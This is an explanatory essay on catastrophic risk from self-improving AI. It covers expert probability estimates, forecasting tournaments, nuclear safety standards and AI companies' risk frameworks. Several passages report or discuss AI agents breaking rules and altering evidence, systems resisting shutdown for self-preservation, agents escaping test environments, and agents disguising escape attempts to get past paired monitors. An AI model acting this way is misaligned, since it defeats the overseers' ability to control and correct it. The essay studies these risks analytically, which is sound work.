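Chan and colleagues worry that automation itself will weaken human oversight. People who stop doing research lose chances to spot problems, and eventually the expertise to recognise them. A system with a hidden flaw could also pass it on when writing the code and training data for its successor. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra as evidence that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

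The best counterargument is that AI could also speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. If AI improved methods of control as quickly as it improved everything else, people might keep up. But they would be relying on AI to check AI, which researchers do not yet know how to do reliably. A system that cheats on its tasks might also cheat when inspecting another system.

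Companies could also slow down. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. A company that slows down alone risks being overtaken, so a slowdown is more realistic if its rivals or a government act too.

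Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, changed his mind in September 2026. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a real risk that people will soon lose control of AI permanently, with disastrous results. His change of mind carries some weight because he had argued for the more hopeful view, but it is still a judgement rather than a measurement of the risk.

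### Why would a machine work against people?

Eden (2016) found in *The Singularity Controversy* that almost all serious writers worry about machines that are indifferent to people, and reject the idea that machines would hate them, as they usually do in films. An indifferent machine could harm people while pursuing some other goal, just as a company that drains a marsh to build a factory harms the frogs without having anything against them.

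The usual argument starts from the observation that some things are useful for almost any goal. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and more money or computing power usually helps. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation may therefore be a basic drive in advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that it could emerge without anyone programming it. If a very capable system resisted correction for this reason, its original goal might make little difference to how dangerous it was.

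This argument shows that resisting shutdown would often be useful, but not that a particular system would resist. Developers train systems to follow instructions and penalise them for causing harm, so the systems' goals are not chosen at random. A system whose goal is to stay within its instructions has a reason to accept being switched off. The most important open question in the argument is probably whether such training will still work on far more capable systems.

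The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI's agents broke rules to pursue a goal and tried to alter the evidence, as Omohundro's argument would predict. But the goal was apparently to understand a test better, and nobody has shown that any system has an aim of its own that persists from one task to the next. The agents acted against human instructions, but a conflict between AI and human survival remains a prediction.

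### From hacking to extinction

A hostile system would also need the means to kill or permanently overpower people. It would have plenty of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million researchers. Copies of the system might spread to other computers and form networks that are hard to shut down. These networks could steal money, hire or deceive people, attack power grids, or help design a pathogen.

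Even so, digital abilities do not turn directly into physical ones. Experiments, factories and supply chains take time, and Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technology very much. Software also depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews. Until robots can do all of this work, a system that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. A system that acts to preserve itself would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, at least for a time, but one that does not plan so far ahead could still kill them. Humans could also permanently lose control, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

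Defenders would have AI as well, so in computer security, attack and defence could speed up at roughly the same rate. Attackers have more of an advantage in biology, because a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while defenders have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

No experiment can test this last step safely, and no past event resembles it. The case for it rests on plausible reasoning about what a far more capable system could do, which is much weaker support than the measurements behind the claim that AI can do AI research. However, the lack of a precedent is not evidence of safety.

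### An obedient explosion

A self-improving system could also cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what its owners wanted. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A country might turn a small lead in AI research into a decisive military advantage within months. Its rivals might threaten or attack it first if they believed rapid self-improvement was coming, even if they were wrong.

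A ruler normally needs soldiers, officials and police who are willing to carry out orders. If AI did their jobs, a small group could seize or keep power with far less cooperation from others. Training AI to obey more reliably would reduce the risk of it acting against its operators' instructions, but would also make it more useful to such a group.

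## What probabilities have experts and forecasters given, and can they be compared?

Nobody can calculate the danger from self-improving AI by counting past disasters, so estimates rely on opinion. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, list estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2120. These range from 0.0005% to 10%, a 20,000-fold difference.

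In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) found 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. They complained that researchers often quote badly made estimates when better ones exist.

### Five sets of figures

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute asked participants at the institute's conference on global catastrophes how likely various causes were to wipe out humanity by 2100. The median answers were 5% for AI, 5% for weapons made by molecular manufacturing, 1% for nuclear war and 19% for all causes together. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) adjusts these figures to the period from 2023 to 2100, which lowers 5% to 4.3%.

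*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), the Global Challenges Foundation's list, estimates the chance of an "infinite impact", in which human life ends or civilisation collapses and never recovers. Pamlin and Armstrong called their figures placeholders and planned to improve them.

Toby Ord gave his personal estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020), putting the total at one in six by 2120. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines the predictions of volunteers. The newest figures in the table come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with two groups, experts and "superforecasters". The latter are people who have done unusually well at predicting events up to about two years ahead.

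| Estimate | Respondents | Method | What counts | Period | AI | Nuclear war | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Conference participants | Questionnaire, median | Extinction | To 2100 | 5% | 1% | 5% (weapons) |
| *12 Risks*, 2015 | Two authors with advisers | Literature and workshops | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | 0–10% | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Personal judgement | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | No separate figure |
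| Metaculus, 2022 | Volunteers | Combined online forecasts | At least 95% of people die | To 2100 | 7.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Median after debate | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | Not asked |
| Tournament, 2022 | Experts in each field | Median after debate | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | Not asked |

These rows measure different things. An event that killed 95% of humanity would leave about 400 million survivors, so it could meet the Metaculus threshold but fall far short of the tournament's. Ord's figures cover 20 more years and include disasters that people survive. They also assume that people will try to prevent these disasters. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that the 10% for AI already allows for a serious effort at prevention, and that the risk would probably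 be far higher without one.

The Metaculus figures contradict each other. Grilo noticed that forecasters gave AI a 7.2% chance of killing at least 95% of people, but gave all causes together only 4.2%. The figures also change quickly. In Grilo's data from October 2022, forecasters gave AI a 9.6% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity, while Hadshar's later summary gives 4%.

The older figures are mainly of historical interest. Nanotechnology seemed as dangerous as AI to attendees at the 2008 conference, but seven years later *12 Risks* put its risk at 0.01%, 500 times lower than the 2008 figure. In between, nobody had built a molecular factory or shown that one was impossible. Reason's *The End of Humanity* reports that two campaigners told the conference they expected such factories within a couple of decades, so attendees may have taken the idea more seriously than others did.

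The first three rows are not independent either. Sandberg, Bostrom, Armstrong and Ord all worked at the same Oxford institute, and Ord and Sandberg contributed to *12 Risks*. Agreement among their figures is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate opinions.

The 2024 assessment that Willis and colleagues wrote for RAND has no row in the table because it gives no probability for AI. Omitting a probability makes the assessment less useful to a government that has to choose, but it also prevents readers from mistaking an estimate for a measurement.

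### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters. They first made forecasts alone. Then, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), experts discussed the questions with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters. The organisers next formed teams that mixed the two groups, and finally showed each team another team's arguments. Forecasters could revise their forecasts at every stage.

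The institute could award prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030 once the answers were known. It could not do that for extinction by 2100, because nobody will know the answer for decades, and nobody would be alive to receive a prize if extinction happened. For these questions it used "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters also predict what the other participants will say, and those who come closest win.

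This encourages people to think about how a careful person would answer, but it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which may be wrong. Superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they already knew. The best scorers also estimated lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) put it at 0.24%.

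Before the tournament began, some of its organisers argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that such contests suit extreme risks poorly, because forecasters get feedback slowly and have few good early signs to go by.

Whether superforecasters rank AI or nuclear weapons as the bigger risk depends on how many deaths the question specifies. They thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. But for a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, they gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance and AI 2.1%. AI experts gave 12% for an AI disaster of that size.

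### Four months of argument

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to bring subject experts and skilled forecasters together so that they would converge on sound figures. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, although the organisers paid people for persuasive arguments. At the end, the AI experts still gave extinction a probability eight times as high as the superforecasters did.

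The format may partly explain this. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies from about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One commenter noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

A second attempt, with more contact between the two sides, also failed to resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The 170-fold gap shows how far apart informed people can be, but it doesn't show how opinion divides in general because the participants were selected for their disagreement.

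Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive can explain at most part of the gap between the two sides. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their figure for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The remaining sixfold gap must come from other disagreements, such as whether a very capable AI would set out to kill people and whether it could. The institute's summary of the debate includes both. Sceptics argued, for instance, that killing the last few million people in remote places would be very hard and would gain an AI little.

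### Who has been right so far?

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI ability, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

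The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while experts had predicted 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The typical member of either group failed to beat two very simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Those rules do well when most questions concern slow trends or rare events that fail to happen. They would also do well every year until the first catastrophe, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence of good judgement about extreme risks. Combining forecasts helped more, and the group median was clearly more accurate than most individuals.

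The institute found no consistent link between forecasters' accuracy and the extinction risks they gave. Such a link would have been a reason to trust one side. The wrong forecasts about AI do give superforecasters a reason to raise their risk figures, which they stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. But they estimated that the risk would rise to only about 1% even if human-level AI were certain to arrive by 2070. They might give a higher figure if they expected it by 2030, but nobody asked them about that date.

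The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030. One, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, is whether a nuclear weapon will have killed more than 1,000 people by then. The answers may help show who predicts well over eight years, though 2100 is much further away.

### The Delphi study of 2026

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), seems far more alarming. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and may then change their own.

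The experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. For each one in which they had expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Assuming governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave catastrophe an average chance of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%, followed by concentration of power at 18%.

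The experts thought sensible, affordable precautions would bring the first two down to 12%. Five of the 24 would stay above 10%, and none would fall below 5%.

These figures depend on what the study counts as catastrophic. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in financial losses or a global loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, which published the full scale, says experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a financial loss of that size is enough even if nobody dies.

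Older technologies have already passed these thresholds. Wheatley and colleagues' later estimates put the cost of Chernobyl and Fukushima at more than $100 billion each, so both would count as catastrophic. Asbestos would too, because it kills more than a million people every five years. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when they found that some harms from AI already cost more than that each year.

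The tournament's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people, by 2030. The Delphi study's 21.5% is about 60 times higher, but the two estimates are compatible, because someone could reasonably expect AI-assisted fraud or a failure of financial software to cost $100 billion and still think mass death very unlikely.

Adding the 18 risks together is also wrong. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But the categories overlap, since an AI that helped design a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the same few events would trigger most of them, the combined chance could be little more than the 21.5% for the largest. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure and warn readers against inferring one.

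They also acknowledge other weaknesses. Specialists in AI risk tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people, who identified their own fields of expertise. The scale may also treat unequal harms as equal, since it puts permanent worldwide dictatorship at the same level as a loss of $100 billion.

The study is good evidence that AI specialists expect very large losses soon. It doesn't show how many of them expect mass deaths, because the answers don't separate deaths from financial losses.

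### What the lists leave out

Most of these lists barely cover five of the six technologies. Nuclear plants, GM crops and nanoparticles do not appear, and the headings that sound like them refer to nuclear war, engineered pathogens and molecular manufacturing.

Two others, autonomous weapons and climate engineering, appear only within broader categories. The Delphi study groups autonomous weapons with computer viruses and with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Metaculus combined climate engineering with climate change and gave them a 1.6% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity. Nobody can work out how much of that comes from climate engineering, which might reduce the risk from warming as well as add risks of its own.

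Self-improving AI comes closest to having a probability estimate, because people who estimate the chance of extinction from AI usually have very capable systems in mind. But their estimates cover any way AI could cause disaster, including through systems that never improve themselves and systems that obey a dictator.

A risk's absence from a report is sometimes weak evidence that the risk is small. Pamlin and Armstrong left out chemical pollution because they thought its impact too limited, and they would probably have said the same of nanoparticles. But they left out other threats for reasons unrelated to size, either because nobody can do anything about them, as with a nearby burst of gamma rays from space, or because other headings seemed to cover them.

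The tournament shows that a missing estimate can mislead. The main contest had no question about engineered pathogens, because the funders feared that publishing the discussion might spread dangerous information. The institute asked most of the participants about them in a separate survey, and superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, more than a third of their figure for AI.

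Physical and biological limits on how far harm can spread are therefore much better evidence about the risks of reactors, GM crops and nanoparticles than the absence of these technologies from a list.

### Who answered, and how they heard the question

Specialists in a danger have usually decided that it is serious, so a panel of them leaves out many people who looked at the subject and thought it unimportant. In the tournament, about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI the greatest threat to humanity. One commenter on the results suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world may also be unusually open to strange ideas.

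Superforecasters may have the opposite bias. They earned the name by answering questions about politics and economics over short periods, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy. That habit would make their forecasts less accurate if AI causes a sharp break with the past.

The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of respondents. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about a million. People seem to start from the numbers that the format brings to mind, such as 1 to 99 for a percentage or the chance of winning a lottery for odds.

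A member of the institute's staff thought that experts and superforecasters would be much less sensitive to this, since experts already had settled views and superforecasters were used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect is so large that even a much weaker version would matter. If using odds lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% would become 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' figure.

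The way researchers combine answers can change the result. Suppose five people give 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median is 1%, but the mean is 11%, almost entirely because of the 50% answer. The tournament reported medians and the Delphi study reported means, so the Delphi figures would probably be higher even if the two groups gave the same answers.

Readers can also misunderstand the margins of error. The Delphi study gives a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around its highest figure. This interval measures the uncertainty in the average opinion of such experts, not how far that average may be from the truth.

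Tournament participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war too, which suggests that part of each answer reflects a general outlook. If so, the ratio between two risks may be more trustworthy than either figure alone. AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction according to superforecasters, experts and the 2008 survey, but the ratio is 19 on Metaculus and 100 in Ord's book. For smaller disasters, superforecasters rated nuclear war as the more likely cause. The ratios give some support for ranking AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction, but much less support for any specific estimate of the difference.

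### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Calculated probabilities may look safer than opinions, especially when they are tiny. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained the catch in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A scientist who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has really shown that it has that chance if the argument is sound. The theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or somebody could have made a slip in the arithmetic. The full probability is

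P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second part of the sum is then 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall chance, when the calculation gives 1 in a billion |
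|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The overall figure is mostly a judgement about how often such arguments fail and how bad things would be if this one did. Making the calculation more precise hardly helps. A second, independent argument is much more useful, because if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in a million.

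Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people feared that it would create something able to destroy the Earth. Physicists could answer with theory, but also with the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying them. The cosmic-ray argument would still hold if part of the theory turned out to be wrong.

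Scientists do make mistakes of this kind. In 1954 American bomb designers expected a test at Bikini Atoll to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. The fallout sickened nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Beard and colleagues describe a more recent disagreement over the risk that influenza research might accidentally start a pandemic. Two groups of scientists used the same simple model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape. Their answers were more than ten million times apart, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. Reactor analysts made a smaller error, as billion-dollar accidents proved about 100 times as frequent as their curves implied.

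Very small probabilities based on opinion are as vulnerable to mistaken reasoning as those based on calculation. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that they have badly misunderstood AI, and the risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The experts' estimate of 3% by 2100 changes much less. If there is a 20% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the true risk is then zero, the estimate falls only to 2.4%. It would fall much further only for someone who thought the experts were very probably wrong.

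## Should AI be held to the safety standards of nuclear plants?

Even an uncertain estimate of a risk can be enough to make a decision if it is far above what people would accept. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, thinks this is true of the published estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction. He compared AI with nuclear power in an interview, Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025).

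1. An acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year.
2. Extinction is much worse than a meltdown, so an acceptable chance of extinction must be lower still, between one in 100 million and one in a billion.
3. The heads of leading AI companies have put the chance of catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, so their systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

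In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell asks governments, rather than companies, to set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of consequence. Developers would then have to show that a system met that limit before releasing it, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines already do, he says in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*.

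### Is one in ten million the real standard?

No regulator in the OECD survey sets a limit as strict as one in ten million for meltdowns. The strictest core damage criteria that Gordon and colleagues list are one in a million per reactor-year, and the common benchmark is one in 100,000. The survey lists one in ten million only for other things, such as large releases of radioactive material. India's regulator applies it to large early releases that start with a fault inside a plant at full power, and Swedish operators use it as a target.

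Russell repeated the figure at a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that European plants must keep the risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). But Finland and France limit the risk of core damage at new plants to 1 in 100,000 a year, and Swiss law allows 1 in 10,000 at existing plants. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives Russell's figure as 1 in a million, which matches the Dutch limit.

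The comparison is weaker with the corrected figure, but it still holds. If a 1 in 100,000 chance of a meltdown each year is acceptable, and extinction must be 10 to 100 times less likely, the limit for extinction is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million a year. That is 100 times looser than Russell's limit, but even a 0.1% risk each year would be at least 1,000 times too high.

Reactor criteria also apply to each reactor separately, whereas a limit on extinction risk has to cover the whole world. If ten companies were building dangerous AI, each could account for only a tenth of the allowed risk.

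Russell has also compared the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids. In testimony in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said that AI should pose no greater risk than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people might accept about 1 in 100 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. An asteroid as large as the one that wiped out the dinosaurs strikes about that often. Nobody agreed to this risk, and until recently nobody could do anything about it, but it is a better benchmark than a meltdown because it also concerns human extinction.

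### Ten per cent over how long?

Reactor criteria are expressed per year, but most of the company heads' estimates don't specify a period. The estimates also cover different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Dario Amodei's figure of 10 to 25% was for a catastrophic outcome, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

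The table assumes a 10% chance of extinction and shows how far it exceeds Russell's limits over different periods.

| Period for the 10% | Risk per year | Compared with 1 in 100 million | Compared with 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 10 million times higher | 100 million times higher |
| 10 years | 1% | 1 million times higher | 10 million times higher |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 100,000 times higher | 1 million times higher |

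Russell's "100,000 to a million" is therefore right if he meant a 10% chance of extinction over a century. In New Delhi he said that AI companies were off by "a factor of 10 to 50 million", which fits a 10 to 50% chance of extinction within one year, compared with one in 100 million. He didn't specify a period either time.

Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, about a million times Russell's looser limit.

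Much lower estimates also exceed the limit. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 5,000 times the limit. Even the lowest figure in Rose Hadshar's list, 0.0005% by 2120, comes to about five times the limit. Anyone who accepts the limit and any of these estimates has to conclude that AI is too dangerous.

But the estimates may be worthless. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Australia, told AFP that such percentages were "absolutely unscientific", and Russell himself testified that he could not say where they came from. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to avoid it looks acceptable, even though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability.

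Russell's argument doesn't depend on the estimates. A company that wants to run a reactor has to show regulators that it is safe. On this view, AI fails because nobody has shown that its risk is below the limit. Homeland Security News Wire instead puts the burden of proof on those who claim that there is a danger. Russell's position seems fairer for systems that have already broken out of their test environments, since the developer chose to build them, profits from them and holds most of the evidence. Still, no developer could prove from experience that a risk was as low as 1 in 100 million a year, because that would take about 300 million years without an extinction, at the usual 95% confidence.

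### Individual and societal limits

Some nuclear regulators limit deaths directly, so we can compare their rules with an extinction risk without guessing how much worse extinction is than a meltdown.

An individual risk limit caps each person's yearly chance of dying in an accident at the plant. The Dutch limit is one in a million. Britain has a basic level of 1 in 10,000, which new plants should at least meet, and an objective of one in a million, below which the regulator will generally not press for improvements. Since extinction would kill everyone, each person's yearly chance of dying in it is the same as the yearly chance of extinction. If AI carries a 10% risk of extinction per century, that chance is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times Britain's basic level and a thousand times the Dutch limit. The superforecasters' figure is about half the British basic level but about 50 times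 the Dutch limit.

Individual limits take no account of how many people die together. Societal risk limits do. For accidents that kill n people, where n is more than 10, the Dutch limit is

0.001 / n² per year.

An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times rarer. Britain gives figures for only one size of accident. For 100 deaths, the basic level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the objective is 1 in ten million. To extend the basic level to larger accidents, we have to assume how fast the permitted frequency falls. If it falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it is

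0.001 / n per year.

| Deaths | Dutch limit per year | British basic level per year, extended in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 million | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |

The extended British figure would allow a technology to cause extinction once in about 8 trillion years, some 600 times the age of the universe. The Dutch rule would allow this once in 67 sextillion years (67 followed by 21 zeros).

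Both regulators wrote their rules for power stations, where physics limits how bad an accident can be. The worst accident in the reactor studies eventually kills about 100,000 people, and the Dutch rule counts only deaths from high doses, not later cancers. Dividing by n² expresses how much worse people find one large accident than many small ones, but the Dutch were not asked whether they would apply the same formula to an accident that could kill everyone.

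The results are also useless as limits. Large asteroids alone pose a risk about 80,000 times the extended British figure, so a government that enforced that figure would forbid AI from adding even one ten-thousandth to a danger people already live with. The rules also cover only harm, so an AI system that helped prevent pandemics might break both of them while lowering the total risk of extinction.

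Even so, Russell's limit of one in 100 million is lenient by the standards of societal risk, about 80,000 times looser than the extended British figure. There is also no single nuclear standard to borrow. For extinction, the two rules differ by a factor of 8.2 billion because one divides by n and the other by n². Someone who wants to treat AI like nuclear power still has to decide how much extra weight to give to deaths that happen together.

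### What AI companies measure instead

AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which commit a company to certain safeguards once a system can do a specified thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "high" if it could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and "critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For self-improvement, a model reaches "critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it can bring about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

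A capability threshold measures a hazard rather than a risk. It leaves out how likely anyone is to use the system harmfully and how often the safeguards fail. A model that 50 vetted researchers use and a model that anyone can download may cross the same threshold but pose very different risks.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that companies should decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which AI capabilities would exceed it. Suppose a government will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a successful biological attack, and 20 groups a year would attempt one. To stay within that limit, AI could raise each group's chance of success by at most 5 in a million. A company could then try to work out which test results would indicate an increase that large. Koessler and her co-authors still advised companies to base their decisions mainly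 on capabilities, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.

Companies can also change the rules they set for themselves. Prothom Alo reports that in 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate the industry. The owner of a nuclear plant cannot drop a legal limit for that reason.

### Calculating the chance of losing control

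Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI safety, proposed in 2025 that companies calculate the probability that an extremely powerful AI would escape human control. He called this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project. Compton reportedly said in 1959 that the first bomb test had gone ahead because the chance of destroying the Earth was slightly less than three in a million.

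The bomb scientists' work is a poor precedent for such a number. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that nuclear reactions in the air could not release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it. Bethe later insisted that this made the disaster impossible, not just improbable. The physicists could reach a firm answer because they had equations for the reactions, whereas nobody has equations for how a system more capable than people would behave.

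Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT instead had language models play four games in which one side supervises or tries to catch the other. They rated the players with Elo points, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91%. They calculated that a chain of weaker models could successfully supervise a system 400 points stronger 52% of the time in debates, 13.5% in a game of hidden roles, 10% in finding flaws planted in computer code and 9% in a war game. Tegmark put the Compton constant at about 90%.

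The experiments give good reason to doubt that weaker systems can supervise stronger ones, but they give much less support to the 90% figure. That figure depends on the choice of a 400-point gap. It also assumes that the stronger system is trying to get past its supervisors, so at most it gives the chance of failure if the system does try.

Others have tried to adapt probabilistic safety assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two proposals from 2025 that borrow from nuclear power and aviation. Anna Katariina Wisakanto's group traces paths from a system's abilities to harm in society and asks assessors to estimate the likelihood and severity of each. Siméon Campos's group starts with a tolerable level of risk and uses it to set limits on what a model can do and minimum standards for how well its safeguards work.

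The calculation can take the same form as for a reactor. Suppose a company's AI agents try to break out of their test environment ten times a year, and two monitoring programs each miss 1 attempt in 100. If the monitors fail independently, an agent escapes unnoticed once in 1,000 years on average. But if half the disguises that fool one monitor also fool the other, an agent escapes unnoticed once in 20 years. A capable agent may also search for a disguise that works on both monitors, whereas a flood that disables two generators does so by accident.

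Reactor analysts can also build up experience because a reactor's design stays much the same for decades. AI companies replace their models within months, and Ziosi and colleagues say that the pace of change has left no stable scientific consensus.

Engineers also know how often reactor parts fail. Gordon and colleagues report that Canada requires reactor safety systems to fail less than once in 1,000 times they are needed, and shutdown to fail less than once in 100,000. Demonstrating the 1 in 1,000 figure with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and demonstrating 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Running an AI model 300,000 times is fairly cheap, so in this respect AI is easier to test than a reactor. But the runs reveal little about situations the testers did not think of, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

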